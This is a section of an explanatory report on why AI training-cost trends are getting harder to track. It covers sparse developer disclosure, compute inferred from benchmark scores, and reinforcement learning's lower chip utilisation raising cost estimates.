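### Why the record is getting harder to follow

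The 2024 trend relied on models whose size, training text or hardware outsiders could estimate. Coverage in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* depends on what companies publish, and the leading companies now publish little about their largest models. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores.

Inferring compute from benchmark scores can show roughly which models are large, but it is a weak basis for a cost trend. It assumes that a new model gets about the same score from a given amount of compute as the models with known figures. If the developer used better training methods, the inferred compute and cost would be too high, and the efficiency gain would look like higher spending.

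A cost estimate can be wrong even when the FLOP count is right, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. If half of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run were reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the other half pretraining at 35%, both rates within the ranges Denain and Wu assumed, the run would take about 900 million H100-hours. At $2 per hour it would cost $1.8 billion, compared with $800 million if it were all pretraining.

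Reinforcement learning took about 70% of Beam's GPU-hours but was a negligible part of training for most models in the 2024 regression. Converting FLOP to dollars at pretraining efficiency would therefore understate recent cost growth. A developer can also release several models built on one pretraining run, each with more reinforcement learning than the last. Cottier and colleagues excluded fine-tuned versions of models already in their list, which avoided double counting when fine-tuning was cheap. Today, the same rule could exclude a run that cost more than the original pretraining.
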